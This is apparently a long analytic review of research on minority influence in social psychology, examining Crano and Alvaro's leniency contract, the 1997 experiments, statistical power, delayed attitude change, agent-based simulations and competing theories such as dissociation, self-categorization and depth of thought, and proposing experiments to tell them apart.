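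Attitudes to gun control changed when the message was about gay soldiers but not when it was about gun control. If the results of both experiments are right, this difference depended on whether the message mentioned the issue, rather than on either issue being especially easy to change people's minds about. This is the strongest support for the idea that readers resist only where they expect to be persuaded.

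Later accounts differ on which side the second message took. Cruz says it opposed gun control, while Bohner and colleagues say the minority argued for stricter gun laws. Cruz's description fits the theory better, because a progressive student body would probably have favoured gun control already. Many participants would then have agreed with a minority of students calling for stricter laws, and would have had nothing to be lenient about. It would also have been odd to present that view as unusual.

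If Cruz is right, both experiments tested whether progressive students would move in a conservative direction. Neither shows whether a progressive minority could move a conservative majority the other way. The two cases are the same under the model, but the experience might differ in practice. A member of a strict religious community who softens on a moral question may have much more to lose than a student who privately becomes slightly less keen on gun control.

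### Study 3: a majority and a threatened group

The last experiment, with 66 participants, tested the influence of majorities. The majority changed participants' attitudes on the focal issue but not on the related one when their own group was under threat. The in-group minority had the opposite effect.

A threat to the group rules out leniency towards a minority, but it can make a majority more persuasive, because members then have more reason to care what the rest of the group thinks. If a town planned to close a cycling club's track, for example, members would probably care more than usual about what most of the club thought.

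The result helps to explain why the majority had no effect in Study 1, where little was at stake for the group. It also means that Bohner and colleagues summarize the 1997 paper too simply when they write that the same arguments change attitudes on the issue itself if an in-group majority presents them. That was true for the threatened group in Study 3, but there was no sign of it in Study 1.

Study 3 gives less support to the idea of an attitude network, since a real change in the focal attitude should have spread to the related one. Crano and Alvaro could answer that the related attitude changes only when the focal one is blocked from changing, because the message's pressure then has nowhere else to go. But the theory would then need to explain why pressure spreads between linked attitudes only some of the time. Moscovici would say that participants went along with the majority without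 thinking about the arguments, so their focal attitude hadn't really changed and there was nothing to spread. A third possibility is that the related attitude did change, but by too little for an experiment with 66 people to detect.

### How small a change could the experiments have missed?

Sample size matters when interpreting the changes Alvaro and Crano found, and even more when interpreting the cases where they found none. The table shows roughly what each experiment could detect. It assumes participants were divided evenly among three sources in Studies 1 and 2 and between two conditions in Study 3. The last column uses the same illustrative nine-point scale as before, with a standard deviation of 2.

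| Experiment | Participants | People per group | Difference with an 80% chance of detection | The same difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 222 | 74 | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.9 |
| Study 2 | 78 | 26 | 0.79 standard deviations | 1.6 |
| Study 3 | 66 | 33 | 0.70 standard deviations | 1.4 |

On these assumptions, even Study 1 could easily have missed a change of half a point in attitudes to gay soldiers. This matters because displacement requires the focal attitude to stay the same. If the message had moved both attitudes by similar amounts, but only the change on gun control reached statistical significance, the published pattern would look like displacement when it was really generalization. Ruling this out requires testing whether attitudes to gun control changed significantly more than attitudes to gay soldiers.

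Study 2 makes this explanation less likely, because bad luck would have had to affect the focal attitude in both studies. But Study 2 was so small that its success is slightly surprising. If the true shift was 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.8 points, an experiment with 26 people per group would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The true shift may have been larger, or Alvaro and Crano may have been lucky. In groups of this size, a difference has to be at least 0.56 standard deviations to be significant, so small experiments that succeed tend to exaggerate the effect.

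### Did leniency cause the shift?

Alvaro and Crano varied the source and kept the message the same, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the source, provided that participants were randomly assigned a version. They measured leniency, rather than varying it, by looking at how participants rated the source and argued with the message. Readers of the in-group minority's message were more lenient and also changed their views on gun control, but the leniency may not have caused the change.

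Persuasion researchers have long argued about what people's thoughts can reveal. They often ask people to write down their thoughts, then count the favourable and unfavourable ones. Wood describes experiments from 1996 and 1998 in which researchers altered people's thoughts directly and people's acceptance of a message changed to match, so thoughts can affect attitudes. But in a few other studies, the attitude came first and the thoughts seemed to follow from it, perhaps to justify what people already felt.

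The same might have happened here. A student who had become slightly more conservative for some other reason would raise fewer objections to a conservative message, and so would look lenient. The change of attitude would then have caused the shortage of objections, rather than resulted from it.

The source also differed in more than its claim to leniency. Alvaro and Crano themselves attribute the effect of in-group minorities to their distinctiveness, their unexpected position and the identity they share with their audience. Any of these could make readers think harder about the message without making them more lenient toward it. Wood mentions a related finding, that minorities are influential when they speak up where dissent is risky, such as in face-to-face discussion. Listeners may conclude that anyone who takes that risk must be sincere. A student who opposes gay soldiers on a progressive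 campus may lose friends over it, while an outsider with the same view has less to fear. Readers might therefore have raised fewer objections to the fellow student's message because they respected the student or found the student more convincing.

A direct test would vary how lenient people are while keeping the source the same. All the participants could read the message from a minority of fellow students, with half of them told to write an objection to each argument. If leniency causes the shift on gun control, the shift should shrink or disappear in that half. The researchers could also ask some readers of the out-group's message to follow the arguments without criticizing them, which should produce a shift where there was none before. A test like this is needed because the theory is only one of several explanations that predict the fewer objections in the 1997 experiments.

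It is also unclear why readers would hold firm on the issue itself. Bohner and colleagues quote the 1997 paper's explanation that "receivers resist so as to avoid identification with the minority position". Yet participants rated the in-group minority more favourably than either of the other sources. People can like someone and still not want others to think they share that person's opinions. An experiment could test this by comparing readers who expect others to see their answers with readers who are sure that nobody will. If readers worry only about what other people think, complete privacy should let their attitudes to gay soldiers change as well, but it should make little difference if they don't want to think of themselves as siding with the minority.

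Both successful tests of the in-group minority used the same two issues and used students to represent a majority. A university is a loose group. Its members may care less about harmony than members of a church or a small political party do, which could make them less lenient, but they may also have less at stake in a disagreement, which could make them more lenient. The reliance on one pair of issues is a more serious limitation, because something peculiar to gay soldiers and gun control in 1990s America, such as the way politicians grouped them together, could have produced the result in both directions.

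Wood, who thanks Crano for comments on a draft of the review, was impressed by the experiments but warned that minorities often fail to have any effect even on indirect measures. When Bohner and colleagues tried to repeat the main features of Study 2 in Germany with different issues, they found no indirect change. The 1997 experiments left open whether a shift on a related issue lasts and eventually changes people's minds about the original one, and Crano and Xin Chen had meanwhile taken up that question.

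## Does the audience later change its mind on the original issue?

The model's second prediction is that the audience sometimes changes its mind on the original issue later, and that the shift on the related issue causes this change. A reader who still opposes the helmet law but now views speed cameras more favorably holds two attitudes that fit together less well than before. Alvaro and Crano expect people to restore the balance over time, a process Jung and Bramson call cognitive rebalancing. The reader could return to their earlier view of speed cameras, or they could come to favor the helmet law, which would be delayed focal change.

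Alvaro and Crano expect people to change their minds later on the focal issue only if the indirect change is "sizeable", but they don't say how large that is. Presumably someone can become slightly more favorable to speed cameras and still firmly oppose the helmet law for years.

Because balance can return in either direction, the theory is consistent with the focal attitude changing later or staying the same. But it rules out a lasting mismatch between the two attitudes. If the reader still likes speed cameras six months later and opposes the helmet law as firmly as ever, rebalancing hasn't happened. To test this, researchers have to measure both attitudes right after the message and again later.

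It is also odd that an imbalance should affect someone who doesn't know about it. Participants who saw no connection between gay soldiers and gun control had no obvious inconsistency to resolve. The network might adjust automatically, but a link too faint to notice may also be too weak to change the focal attitude. If links can be stronger in one direction than the other, as Dickel proposes, the effect back on the focal attitude may be weaker still.

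### The evidence for delayed change

Crano and Chen tested the prediction in *The Leniency Contract and Persistence of Majority and Minority Influence* (1998). According to Jung and Bramson's summary, attitude change on a related issue was associated with later change on the original issue when an in-group minority had presented a strong message. This is the pattern one would expect if the first change eventually led to the second.

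It is still only an association, because experimenters can decide at random who reads a strong message but not whose related attitude will change. Some readers may have found the arguments more convincing than others did. Those readers would be more likely to change their minds on the related issue straight away, and on the focal issue once their reluctance wore off, even if neither change caused the other. Jung and Bramson, who are sympathetic to the theory, call the role of rebalancing "a conjecture".

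A better test would change the related attitude separately. After the newsletter piece, half the readers could see a convincing article against speed cameras. If rebalancing causes delayed focal change, these readers should be less likely than the others to come to support the helmet law. The experimenters could also leave out the dissenters and persuade some cyclists to support speed cameras. If changing the related attitude can change the focal one, these cyclists' attitudes to helmets should eventually shift too.

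Delayed change may be hard to detect even if the theory is right. Suppose the link in the earlier illustration works equally well in reverse. A reader whose support for speed cameras rose by 0.8 points, and who then adjusts their view of the helmet law to match, will become 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points more favourable to the law. If half the readers do this and the other half return to their earlier view of speed cameras, average support for the law rises by 0.2 points, too little to detect reliably without thousands of participants. Researchers can see the effect more clearly by looking only at readers whose related attitude moved a lot, but those readers are self-selected.

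Alvaro and Crano also cite two later publications as finding delayed change, one of their own from 2013 and one by Crano and Lyrintzis from 2015 on linked political attitudes. Crano is an author of all three, so they do not confirm the finding independently. Few other researchers have looked for delayed change. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change*, counts 271 empirical studies of minority influence published between 1960 and 2020, and observes that researchers rarely measured people's reactions a second time.

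Prislin also points out that the results depend on the setting. Solitary readers tend to change on indirect measures, but in groups that must discuss an issue and decide together, researchers have often seen people openly change their minds on the issue itself. A cycling club is more like these groups. Its members meet the dissenters again and can ask them questions, so ordinary argument might persuade them to support the helmet law, whatever they think about speed cameras.

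### Could readers just be forgetting the source?

In what persuasion researchers call a sleeper effect, people hear a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, and the message influences them more later than it did at first. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield introduced the term in 1949, after studying how the US Army's *Why We Fight* films affected opinion during the Second World War. They suggested that people forget the source of a message sooner than its content.

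Hovland and Walter Weiss cast doubt on that explanation in 1951, when they found that most participants could still name the source. They proposed instead that people remember both the message and its source but stop connecting them. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) favors a third account, in which the message and the reason to discount it push opinion in opposite directions with about equal force, so opinion changes little at first. The effect of the discounting then fades faster than the effect of the message.

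The sleeper effect was notoriously hard to reproduce. Seven earlier tests with 656 participants had found only a relative sleeper effect, in which a trusted source loses its advantage over a distrusted one because the trusted source's influence fades. This can happen without anyone moving toward the distrusted source. Researchers who only compared minorities with majorities could mistake the same pattern for delayed minority influence, since a minority would seem to catch up as the majority's influence faded. Delayed focal change requires the audience to be closer to the minority's position than it was right after the message.

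Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out when a real sleeper effect occurs. It appeared reliably when participants noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards why they should discount them, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. The last experiment measured opinions again after six weeks. It found a significant sleeper effect of 0.30 on the researchers' standardized scale when the discounting cue came after the message, compared with an estimate of −0.08 when the cue came before it.

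In the leniency contract, readers have to know from the start that the author belongs to their group, and they have no particular reason to distrust a fellow member. An ordinary sleeper effect is therefore a less likely explanation if their opinions change later.

A reader who trusts the dissenters may still not want to side with them. Months later, the reader may recall their arguments without feeling awkward about agreeing. Bohner and colleagues include this possibility in their theory, in which people change their attitudes late, on the focal issue or a related one, when they can no longer recall why they rejected the new view. This explanation does not involve the speed cameras.

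Both explanations require a strong message, so that requirement can't distinguish between them. According to Albarracín and colleagues (2017), the usual sleeper effect occurs when the reason for discounting a message becomes less accessible in memory and the message is otherwise strong. A more informative test would be to remind half the participants, before the second questionnaire, that the message came from a small minority with whom most of the group disagreed. The reminder should reduce the delayed change if forgetting caused it, but should make much less difference if readers had rebalanced their attitudes.

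### A simulated population

Delayed change in individuals would matter more if it let a few dissenters win over a whole society. Psychologists can't easily test this in a laboratory, so Jung and Bramson built their simulation. Its 1,600 simulated people occupy a 40 by 40 grid whose edges join up. Each person has two attitudes, which can stand for views on the helmet law and speed cameras. At the start, 1% support the helmet law and half support speed cameras.

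Under the first two rules, people conform to the local majority and shift their related attitude in response to a dissenter whose own attitudes match each other. Under the third rule, rebalancing, anyone who now supports one measure and opposes the other picks one of the two attitudes at random and changes it to match the other.

Suppose someone opposes both measures, while two of their eight neighbours support both and the other six oppose both. This person happens to compare views on the helmet law with one of the two supporters. They disagree, and the neighbour is in the local minority because only two of the eight support the law. The neighbour's attitudes on the two measures match, so the person shifts on speed cameras. A coin toss then decides how the person restores the balance between their own two attitudes.

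| Stage | Helmet law | Speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Opposes | Opposes |
| After comparing views with the dissenter | Opposes | Supports |
| After rebalancing, if the new attitude gives way | Opposes | Opposes |
| After rebalancing, if the old attitude gives way | Supports | Supports |

This person has a 2/8 chance of picking one of the two supporters and a 1/2 chance that the coin then lands in the supporters' favor, so the chance of joining them in a single step is 1/8. The result is the same if the two compare views on speed cameras, because the attitude to the helmet law then changes first.

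Jung and Bramson tried the rules in different combinations. With only the minority rule, support for the helmet law rose to about 50% and stayed there. When they added conformity to the majority but left out rebalancing, support soon died out. With all three rules, either side could win, and support was so volatile that one side could reach 99.8% of the population and still lose. Jung and Bramson concluded that indirect influence and rebalancing together are "a recipe for social change", even when people also conform to the majority.

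### Where the extra dissenters come from

That conclusion needs a large qualification, because most of the dissenters appear in the first step and hardly any result from minority influence. At the start, 16 of the 1,600 people support the helmet law. About 8 of them conform to their neighbours and drop it, leaving 8 supporters and 1,592 opponents. Half of the opponents, 796 people, support speed cameras, so their attitudes are inconsistent under the third rule. About half of these, 398, resolve the inconsistency by supporting the helmet law. About 2 of the remaining 8 supporters abandon the law for the same reason, leaving 6 and bringing the total to 404.

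Support rises from 1% to 25.25% in one step, which matches the average increase of 24.25 percentage points that Jung and Bramson report. They mention the jump and call the 1% figure "a bit misleading". By the same arithmetic, a population that started with no dissenters would have about 400 after the first step. The simulation therefore can't show how an idea gets from 1% of a population to 25%, which is the hardest part for most new ideas.

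Jung and Bramson found that the dissenters' chance of winning rose almost in proportion to their share of the population at the start, and that their enlarged share after the first step was a reasonable guide to that chance. A population that begins with 1% dissenters should therefore end up with everyone supporting the helmet law in roughly one run out of four. The model's rules almost imply this pattern, although Jung and Bramson thought that only large numbers of runs could reveal it.

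After the first step, everyone either supports both measures or opposes both. When two people on different sides compare views, the one who is updating changes one attitude, and a coin toss decides whether the other attitude follows or the first one changes back. The chance of switching sides is therefore one half, whether the neighbour is in the local majority or the local minority. Suppose 400 supporters and 1,200 opponents are thoroughly mixed. A quarter of the opponents pick a supporter and half of those switch, so 150 people become supporters. Three quarters of the supporters pick an opponent and half of those switch, so 150 people become opponents.

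On average, neither side gains. If dissenters start as a quarter of the population, they have a one in four chance of eventually converting everyone. The number of neighbours shouldn't affect these odds, and Jung and Bramson found no significant effect when they varied it from 3 to 26.

The rules remove the disadvantage that conformity would otherwise create for dissenters, but only by assuming that a change prompted by the majority is as easy to undo as one prompted by a dissenter. In a real club, a member who conforms has more people around who share the new view than one who moves toward the dissenters. If conformity lasted even slightly longer, the dissenters' share would tend to shrink. The result also depends on how often people check their attitudes for consistency. When Jung and Bramson made these checks a little less frequent, dissenters won far fewer runs. One likely reason is that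 dissenters whose own attitudes don't match have no influence under the second rule, whereas members of the majority can influence others whether or not their attitudes match.

### Later versions of the simulation

Crano joined Jung and Bramson for a version they published in 2018. The entry *Indirect Minority Influence Model* in the online model library CoMSES Net gives the aim as finding out whether, and under what conditions, a minority opinion can become the majority position. Scott Page and John Miller joined them for a 2021 paper that compared indirect minority influence with cultural drift, in which opinions spread through chance copying. This is the right comparison because the 2016 rules behave much like chance copying after the first step.

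The simulations in the 2021 paper also varied who could influence whom. According to *Supplementary Online Materials for Cultural Drift, Indirect Minority Influence, Network Structure*, the networks included rings, square grids, networks connecting everyone to everyone else, and networks that grow by preferential attachment, where new members tend to link to people who already have many links. CoMSES Net's *An Agent-Based Model of Indirect Minority Influence on Social Change* reports that the population could stay diverse, split into opposing camps or come under the control of a majority, depending on the mechanism and the network. The success of dissenters in one simulation is therefore weak evidence of their chances in a society with different connections.

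A related simulation from April 2025 models workplace innovation, with people of different expertise as the minority. Organizations adapted fastest to sudden market changes with medium tolerance and very low consistency, according to CoMSES Net's profile of Jiin Jung. In the 2016 simulation, however, dissenters did best when everyone restored consistency at every step. The outcomes measured are different, but the contrast is a reason not to treat rebalancing as generally good for new ideas.

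### Does it help dissenters to stick together?

In the 2016 simulation, the long-run result was almost the same whether the first dissenters lived next to each other or were scattered. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, found that their placement did matter in an experiment with real people. They put 456 students from a Chinese university into 16 online networks of about 28 people each. The students answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 99, such as whether the trade war between the United States and China was mainly about economics or politics. They then saw five other people's answers and could revise their own, three times for each question.

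For every question, a computer picked seven people whose answers were close together and far from the rest. In half the networks, three of the five answers that each of these people first saw came from others in this minority, compared with about one under random selection. No participant knew about the arrangement or had instructions to hold firm.

Minority members in the clustered networks kept closer to their original answers, and majority members moved somewhat toward them. Without clustering, the minority had almost no influence. But the majority never adopted the minority's position, and the minority generally moved further toward the majority than the majority did toward it. The evidence for an effect on the majority is also weaker than its p-value of 0.041 suggests, because the analysis treated participants as largely independent. People in the same network had seen one another's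 answers, and there were only 16 networks.

The experiment and the simulation may have produced different results because they clustered people differently. On a grid, when dissenters live side by side, they and the majority hear less from each other. Wu and colleagues changed only which answers the minority saw. Majority members still saw randomly chosen answers, so the dissenters could support one another without becoming less visible to the majority.

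When Wu and colleagues instead showed everyone mostly answers like their own, minority members held out better in the later rounds, but their influence on the majority declined. This suggests that dissenters need both support from each other and contact with everyone else. It doesn't show whether rebalancing contributed to the majority's shift. Participants saw numbers but no arguments, the session lasted about 20 minutes, and the outcome measured was the answer to the question under discussion.

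## Do rival theories explain the same results better?

Psychologists have proposed several other reasons why a minority might change people's minds after a delay, or on a related issue. People may have to work out what the dissenters mean in order to reject it. They may listen only to people they see as part of their own group, think harder about some sources than others, or lose confidence in a view they have defended badly. These theories often predict the same results as the leniency contract, so the most useful experiments test cases where the predictions differ.

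### Working out the principle behind a view

Moscovici thought that people examine a minority's claim more closely than a majority's, and his afterimage experiment seemed to support this. Butera and colleagues describe later replications. Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) found that afterimages shifted after a majority's answers too. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980), who tested only minorities, found the shift only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later pointed out that much of the light from the original blue slide was green, so looking harder at it might produce an afterimage closer to red-purple. When Martin used a pure blue slide in 1995, the afterimage shifted the other way, whether the source was a majority or a minority. A strange answer apparently makes people look harder, however many others agree with it.

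Mugny and Pérez instead applied Moscovici's idea of validation to arguments. Once readers have grasped the principle behind a minority's message, they can apply it elsewhere without accepting the message. A cyclist who decides that the helmet piece is about protecting people against their will could still oppose the helmet law but come to see speed cameras as that kind of protection too.

For abortion and contraception, Mugny and Pérez believed that the principle was tolerance. They asked 168 teenagers to rate people who were for or against abortion. Teenagers on both sides rated supporters of abortion as more tolerant than opponents, but each side tended to think people on its own side were more moral. In another experiment, participants read a minority's case for abortion and then judged either how tolerant or how moral its five main arguments were. Those who judged tolerance became more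 favourable to contraception than those who judged morality, whether the minority was of their own sex or the other.

The leniency contract does not predict this result, because under it readers are gentler with members of their own group. But the experiment apparently had no control group that judged neither morality nor tolerance. The result may have occurred because thinking about morality held people back, rather than because thinking about tolerance moved them.

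### Does arguing back help or hinder?

The two theories disagree most about the effect of objections. Crano and Alvaro expect indirect change in readers who don't argue back. Mugny and Pérez think arguing back can itself cause change, since people have to understand a view to refute it.

The experiment in which participants had to dismiss four of a minority's demands gives some support to each theory, because the participants resisted at first and shifted later. But the late shift largely disappeared among participants whom the researchers reminded of the dismissal just before the second questionnaire. Perhaps dismissing the demands did not contribute to the shift, and people changed once they stopped thinking about the dismissal.

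Butera and colleagues describe an experiment in which Personnaz and Guillon (1985) looked for objections in live discussions about abortion. Either one participant faced three opponents, or three participants faced one. The participants later heard a recording and said what they had been thinking and feeling. Their negative thoughts turned increasingly to what the opponent was saying when they faced one opponent, and to their relationship with the opponents when they faced three. A lenient majority should have had few objections to what the minority said, although people may hold back less in a live argument than when they read a text.

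Mugny and Pérez also found indirect change where people thought less of the minority. They asked some participants to rate how attractive and pleasant a pro-abortion minority and the anti-abortion majority were, and others to rate how young and progressive they were. Participants rated the minority as less attractive and pleasant than the majority, but younger and more progressive. Yet views on contraception shifted more among those who had rated attractiveness and pleasantness. In Alvaro and Crano's 1997 experiments, by contrast, indirect change went with favourable ratings of the source. Alvaro and Crano could reply that the pro-abortion minority had no stated group identity beyond its opinion, so participants had no reason to be lenient towards it.

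Mucchi-Faina and Pagliaro (2008) came closer to varying leniency itself. They told university students about a minority that wanted a comprehensive final exam. The students wrote down good things that might come of meeting this minority, bad things, or both. According to Butera and colleagues, the task made no difference to the minority's influence on attitudes to the exam, but students who had written down both were more favourable to other measures that would make their courses harder.

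If leniency causes indirect change, the students who wrote only good things should have changed at least as much, since they most resembled lenient readers. The result fits Moscovici's view that people weigh the good and bad in a minority's case. The result isn't decisive, because students imagined meeting the minority and did not respond to its arguments one by one.

### When the dissenters' stigma rubs off

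Agreeing with dissenters can also affect how people see themselves. In *Categorización e influencia minoritaria*, Pérez and Mugny (1985) propose that a reader places the source in a group, thinks of the characteristics associated with that group, and takes on those characteristics by adopting the source's opinion. For example, a cyclist who agrees with helmet campaigners risks feeling fussy and timid if most people think of the campaigners that way.

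Mugny and Pérez developed this into dissociation theory. A reader has to decide both whether the minority has a point and what agreeing with it would say about them. If the reader can dissociate these questions, they may refuse to side with the minority but still accept the principle behind its view. If they are too worried about resembling the minority, they don't consider its case at all, and their views on both the issue and the principle stay the same. A minority from the reader's own group can be more threatening than one from outside, because the reader already has something in common with its members and could more easily be mistaken for one of them.

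When a view carries a stigma, dissociation theory predicts that an in-group minority will have less influence than an out-group one. The leniency contract normally predicts the reverse. Butera and colleagues cite a 1985 study of abortion by Pérez and Mugny, separate from their 1987 experiment, in which an out-group minority had more influence on pupils at a Spanish girls' school. This is probably the earlier experiment that Mugny and Pérez report, in which young women did not change their views on abortion or contraception when the message came from women. When it came from men, they became much more favourable to abortion, but not to contraception.

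The leniency contract predicts that the women would cause a shift on contraception and that the men would have little influence, so it was wrong about both. The men's success on abortion isn't quite what Pérez and Mugny expected either. In *Categorización e influencia minoritaria*, which deals with attitudes to pollution, they predicted that a minority from another group would mainly have indirect influence. They also assumed that people usually find it harder to agree with such a minority than with one from their own group, whereas dissociation theory later said the opposite about stigmatized views.

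An experiment that Mugny, Pérez and colleagues in Barcelona published in 1986 is stronger evidence because it didn't use sex to define the groups. Young men and women read a minority's case for abortion. Beforehand, the researchers reminded some of them that the Church opposed abortion. They told others that the Church condemned abortion as a crime and considered people who supported it immoral, irresponsible and selfish. Half the participants also had to choose characteristics that their school shared with the minority.

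After the mild reminder, having to identify with the minority made little difference. After the harsh condemnation, participants who had not identified with the minority became more favourable to contraception than those who had heard the mild reminder. But those who had identified with it moved away from its position on both issues. So a feeling of common identity, which should have made people lenient, removed the minority's indirect influence when agreeing with it risked strong disapproval.

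Crano and Alvaro could say that the Church's condemnation made the minority a threat to the participants' own group and so ended the leniency. That might explain why the minority lost its influence over those who identified with it, but not why the condemnation increased its influence over the others.

But dissociation theory is also hard to refute. Mugny and Pérez allow for change on both attitudes, on neither, or on only one, depending on how much agreeing would threaten people's identity and whether they validate the view. Unless researchers measure threat and validation independently, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

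### Can only "us" persuade?

John Turner's self-categorization theory says that people are influenced only by those they see as similar to themselves in some relevant way. A cyclist expects motorists to have different views about helmets, so a motorist's opinion gives the cyclist no reason for doubt. When another cyclist disagrees, the first does have reason for doubt, and can resolve it by changing their mind, trying to persuade the other cyclist, or deciding that the other cyclist isn't really like them.

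David and Turner tested this in two 1996 studies, which Butera and colleagues summarize. Participants firmly rejected messages from both out-group majorities and out-group minorities. An in-group majority had more influence in public and immediately than in private and later. An in-group minority had the opposite pattern.

This resembles the leniency contract's prediction of delayed focal change, but participants initially agreed with the in-group's message and disagreed with the out-group's. They may have rejected the out-group because they disliked its position. The leniency contract also applies only to people who disagree with the in-group minority.

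In 1999 David and Turner varied how feminists saw a minority of extreme feminists. The extremists may look like outsiders when feminists compare themselves only with each other, but more like part of the group when they compare feminists with non-feminists. The minority had a delayed effect, but no immediate one, mainly when the comparison made it look like part of the group. This is good evidence that group membership matters, and that it depends on the situation as well as on a person's label.

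Self-categorization theory doesn't explain why the minority's influence was delayed. According to the theory, people pay attention to an in-group minority, and this leads to private or delayed change. They should also pay attention to an in-group majority, yet the majority's influence was immediate and public. The leniency contract at least offers a reason for the difference, which is that people don't want to be seen siding with a minority.

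The two theories differ most in what they predict about related issues, but Butera and colleagues report no results on such issues from these studies. Self-categorization theory gives no reason for a related attitude to change before the focal one. If feminists' attitudes on a related issue shifted immediately and their focal attitudes followed, that would favour the leniency contract. If their focal attitudes changed later with no earlier shift on related issues, that would undermine Crano and Alvaro's explanation of delayed change.

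### Thinking harder about some sources

Other psychologists explain influence by how hard people think about a message. To measure this, they often give some people strong arguments and others weak ones. People who read carefully should find the strong arguments much more persuasive, while people who rely on something simpler, such as how many others agree, should react similarly to either kind.

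Diane Mackie (1987) argued that people think harder about majorities. Her participants believed that the United States should maintain a military balance in the Western hemisphere. They heard a recorded discussion in which one speaker gave four arguments for this and another gave four against, then learned which side most students supported. Butera and colleagues report that, across four experiments, participants who learned that the majority disagreed with them moved towards its position on both the issue and a related question. The change was still present a week later and was accompanied by more thought about the majority's arguments. Participants who disagreed with a minority showed no comparable change.

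Mackie's results show that majorities can produce indirect change too. This is consistent with Crano and Alvaro's wider model, in which an in-group majority can change the focal attitude and, through it, related ones. The minority's failure is harder to explain with the model, since the minority also consisted of students. One possible reason is that the participants heard both sides. Lenient listeners may not think of objections themselves, but here the other speaker supplied four.

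Other experimenters found that people thought harder about minorities' arguments. Martin and Hewstone (2003) suggested that self-interest could explain the conflicting results. British participants thought more about arguments for introducing the European single currency, which was against their interests, when the arguments came from a majority. On voluntary euthanasia, which did not threaten their interests in this way, they thought more about a minority's arguments. People may think more about a majority's support for something that would harm them because that support is especially surprising.

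Martin and Hewstone later proposed that whether a message comes from a majority or a minority matters most when the issue is moderately relevant to people, and that a minority then prompts more thought than a majority. If the issue hardly affects them, people tend to go along with the majority without studying the arguments, and if it affects them a lot, they study the arguments whoever makes them. Martin and Hewstone's experiments with Pearl Martin in 2007 supported this, and other studies found that attitudes changed by a minority lasted longer and were harder to reverse.

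Martin and Hewstone's account and the leniency contract make different predictions about issues that affect people strongly. Martin and Hewstone predict that a daily cyclist will study a minority's strong case for helmets and may be persuaded by it. Crano and Alvaro expect the cyclist to resist on helmets and change only on related issues. If people read the minority's message carefully, as Martin and Hewstone propose, they should also find many flaws in weak arguments. Under the leniency contract, they should raise few objections even though the arguments have little effect. Experimenters could test this by counting the objections people raise to an in-group minority's weak arguments.

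De Dreu and De Vries (1993) examined both depth of thought and indirect change. Students read a majority's or minority's case for a university admission exam. Some then divided 100 points between the source's position and their own, which forced them to weigh the two against each other. Others gave each position a separate score out of 100. Among students who gave separate scores, argument quality affected attitudes to the exam more when the arguments came from a majority. Among those who divided the points, the minority had more influence than the majority on a related issue, the link between students' grants and their academic results.

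Mugny and Pérez used a similar task but got what looks like the opposite result. Participants rated how tolerant the pro-abortion minority and the anti-abortion majority were. Views on contraception shifted most when each side had its own 100 points rather than a shared total. De Dreu and De Vries, however, had participants compare themselves with the source, whereas Mugny and Pérez had them compare a minority with a majority. Even so, it is hard to predict whether a direct comparison will help or hurt a minority.

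### Losing confidence in a view

People may keep their opinion but become less sure of it. Tormala, DeSensi and Petty (2007) told undergraduates that either 86% or 14% of students supported a new university policy. Students in the 14% group agreed with the policy less but were also less certain of their attitude. According to Butera and colleagues, students became less certain only when they thought they had resisted because the policy had so little support, and considered that a bad reason. These students were easier to persuade later.

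This could explain delayed change on the focal issue without any change on a related issue. A cyclist might realize that they dismissed the newsletter piece only because hardly anyone in the club agreed with it. They would still oppose the helmet law, but the next good argument for it might change their mind.

The confidence explanation is compatible with leniency, since a polite reader who raises no objections has few good reasons for resisting. But it predicts later change in different people. Readers who became less sure about helmets should be the ones who later change their minds about them, whether or not their view of speed cameras had shifted. Under Crano and Alvaro's rebalancing account, a shift on speed cameras should come first. To test this, researchers would have to measure confidence about helmets and views on speed cameras after the first message, and control whether people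 see a second.

### What does each theory predict?

The table compares the predictions for a strong message from an in-group minority on an issue of moderate personal relevance. The last column gives the prediction for the same message from an out-group minority.

| Theory | Focal attitude | Related attitude | Out-group minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency contract | No immediate change; possible later change after a large related shift | Immediate shift | Usually little or no change on either |
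| Validation and dissociation | Little change if agreeing carries a stigma | Shift if people work out the principle and aren't preoccupied with distancing themselves | Can do as well or better, especially if the view carries a stigma |
| Self-categorization | Little immediate change, then delayed change | No specific prediction | No influence |
| Depth of thought (Martin and Hewstone) | Private change if the arguments stand up to scrutiny | May shift as people think through the issue | No specific prediction |
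| Loss of certainty | No immediate change but less confidence, so a later message may succeed | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |

Only the leniency contract and validation theory explain in detail why the related attitude might change while the focal one doesn't. The Barcelona experiment favours validation, while the 1997 experiments, in which only the in-group minority had an indirect effect, favour leniency. A better test would vary whether people see how the issues are connected.

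### An experiment to separate leniency from validation

Alvaro and Crano say that Mugny's readers make a "self-aware cognitive effort" to understand the minority, but Mugny and Pérez say that people probably work out the principle unconsciously. Indirect change between issues that seem unrelated therefore wouldn't refute their theory. Under their theory, though, pointing out the principle should increase the change, as the tolerance ratings seemed to do. If leniency is the cause, pointing out the principle shouldn't increase the change and might even put readers on their guard about speed cameras.

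Cyclists could first sort a list of laws that includes compulsory helmets and speed cameras. Half would sort the laws by whether they make people safer against their will, which would make the connection between helmets and cameras obvious. The other half would sort them by how much they cost to enforce. Everyone except a control group in each half would then read the same case for compulsory helmets, from either a minority of fellow cyclists or a minority of motorists. The control groups are necessary because the sorting task itself might change people's views on speed cameras.

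| Source | Connection | Leniency predicts for speed cameras | Validation predicts for speed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow cyclists | Not pointed out | Shift | Small shift at most |
| Fellow cyclists | Pointed out | Same shift or smaller | Larger shift, unless agreeing carries a stigma |
| Motorists | Not pointed out | Little or no shift | Small shift at most |
| Motorists | Pointed out | Little or no shift | Larger shift |

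The researchers would also need to count objections, ask how readers felt about the source, and check at the end who had noticed the connection. A shift only among readers of the fellow cyclists' message, whether or not the connection was pointed out, would support leniency. If pointing out the connection produced a shift regardless of who wrote the message, that would support validation.

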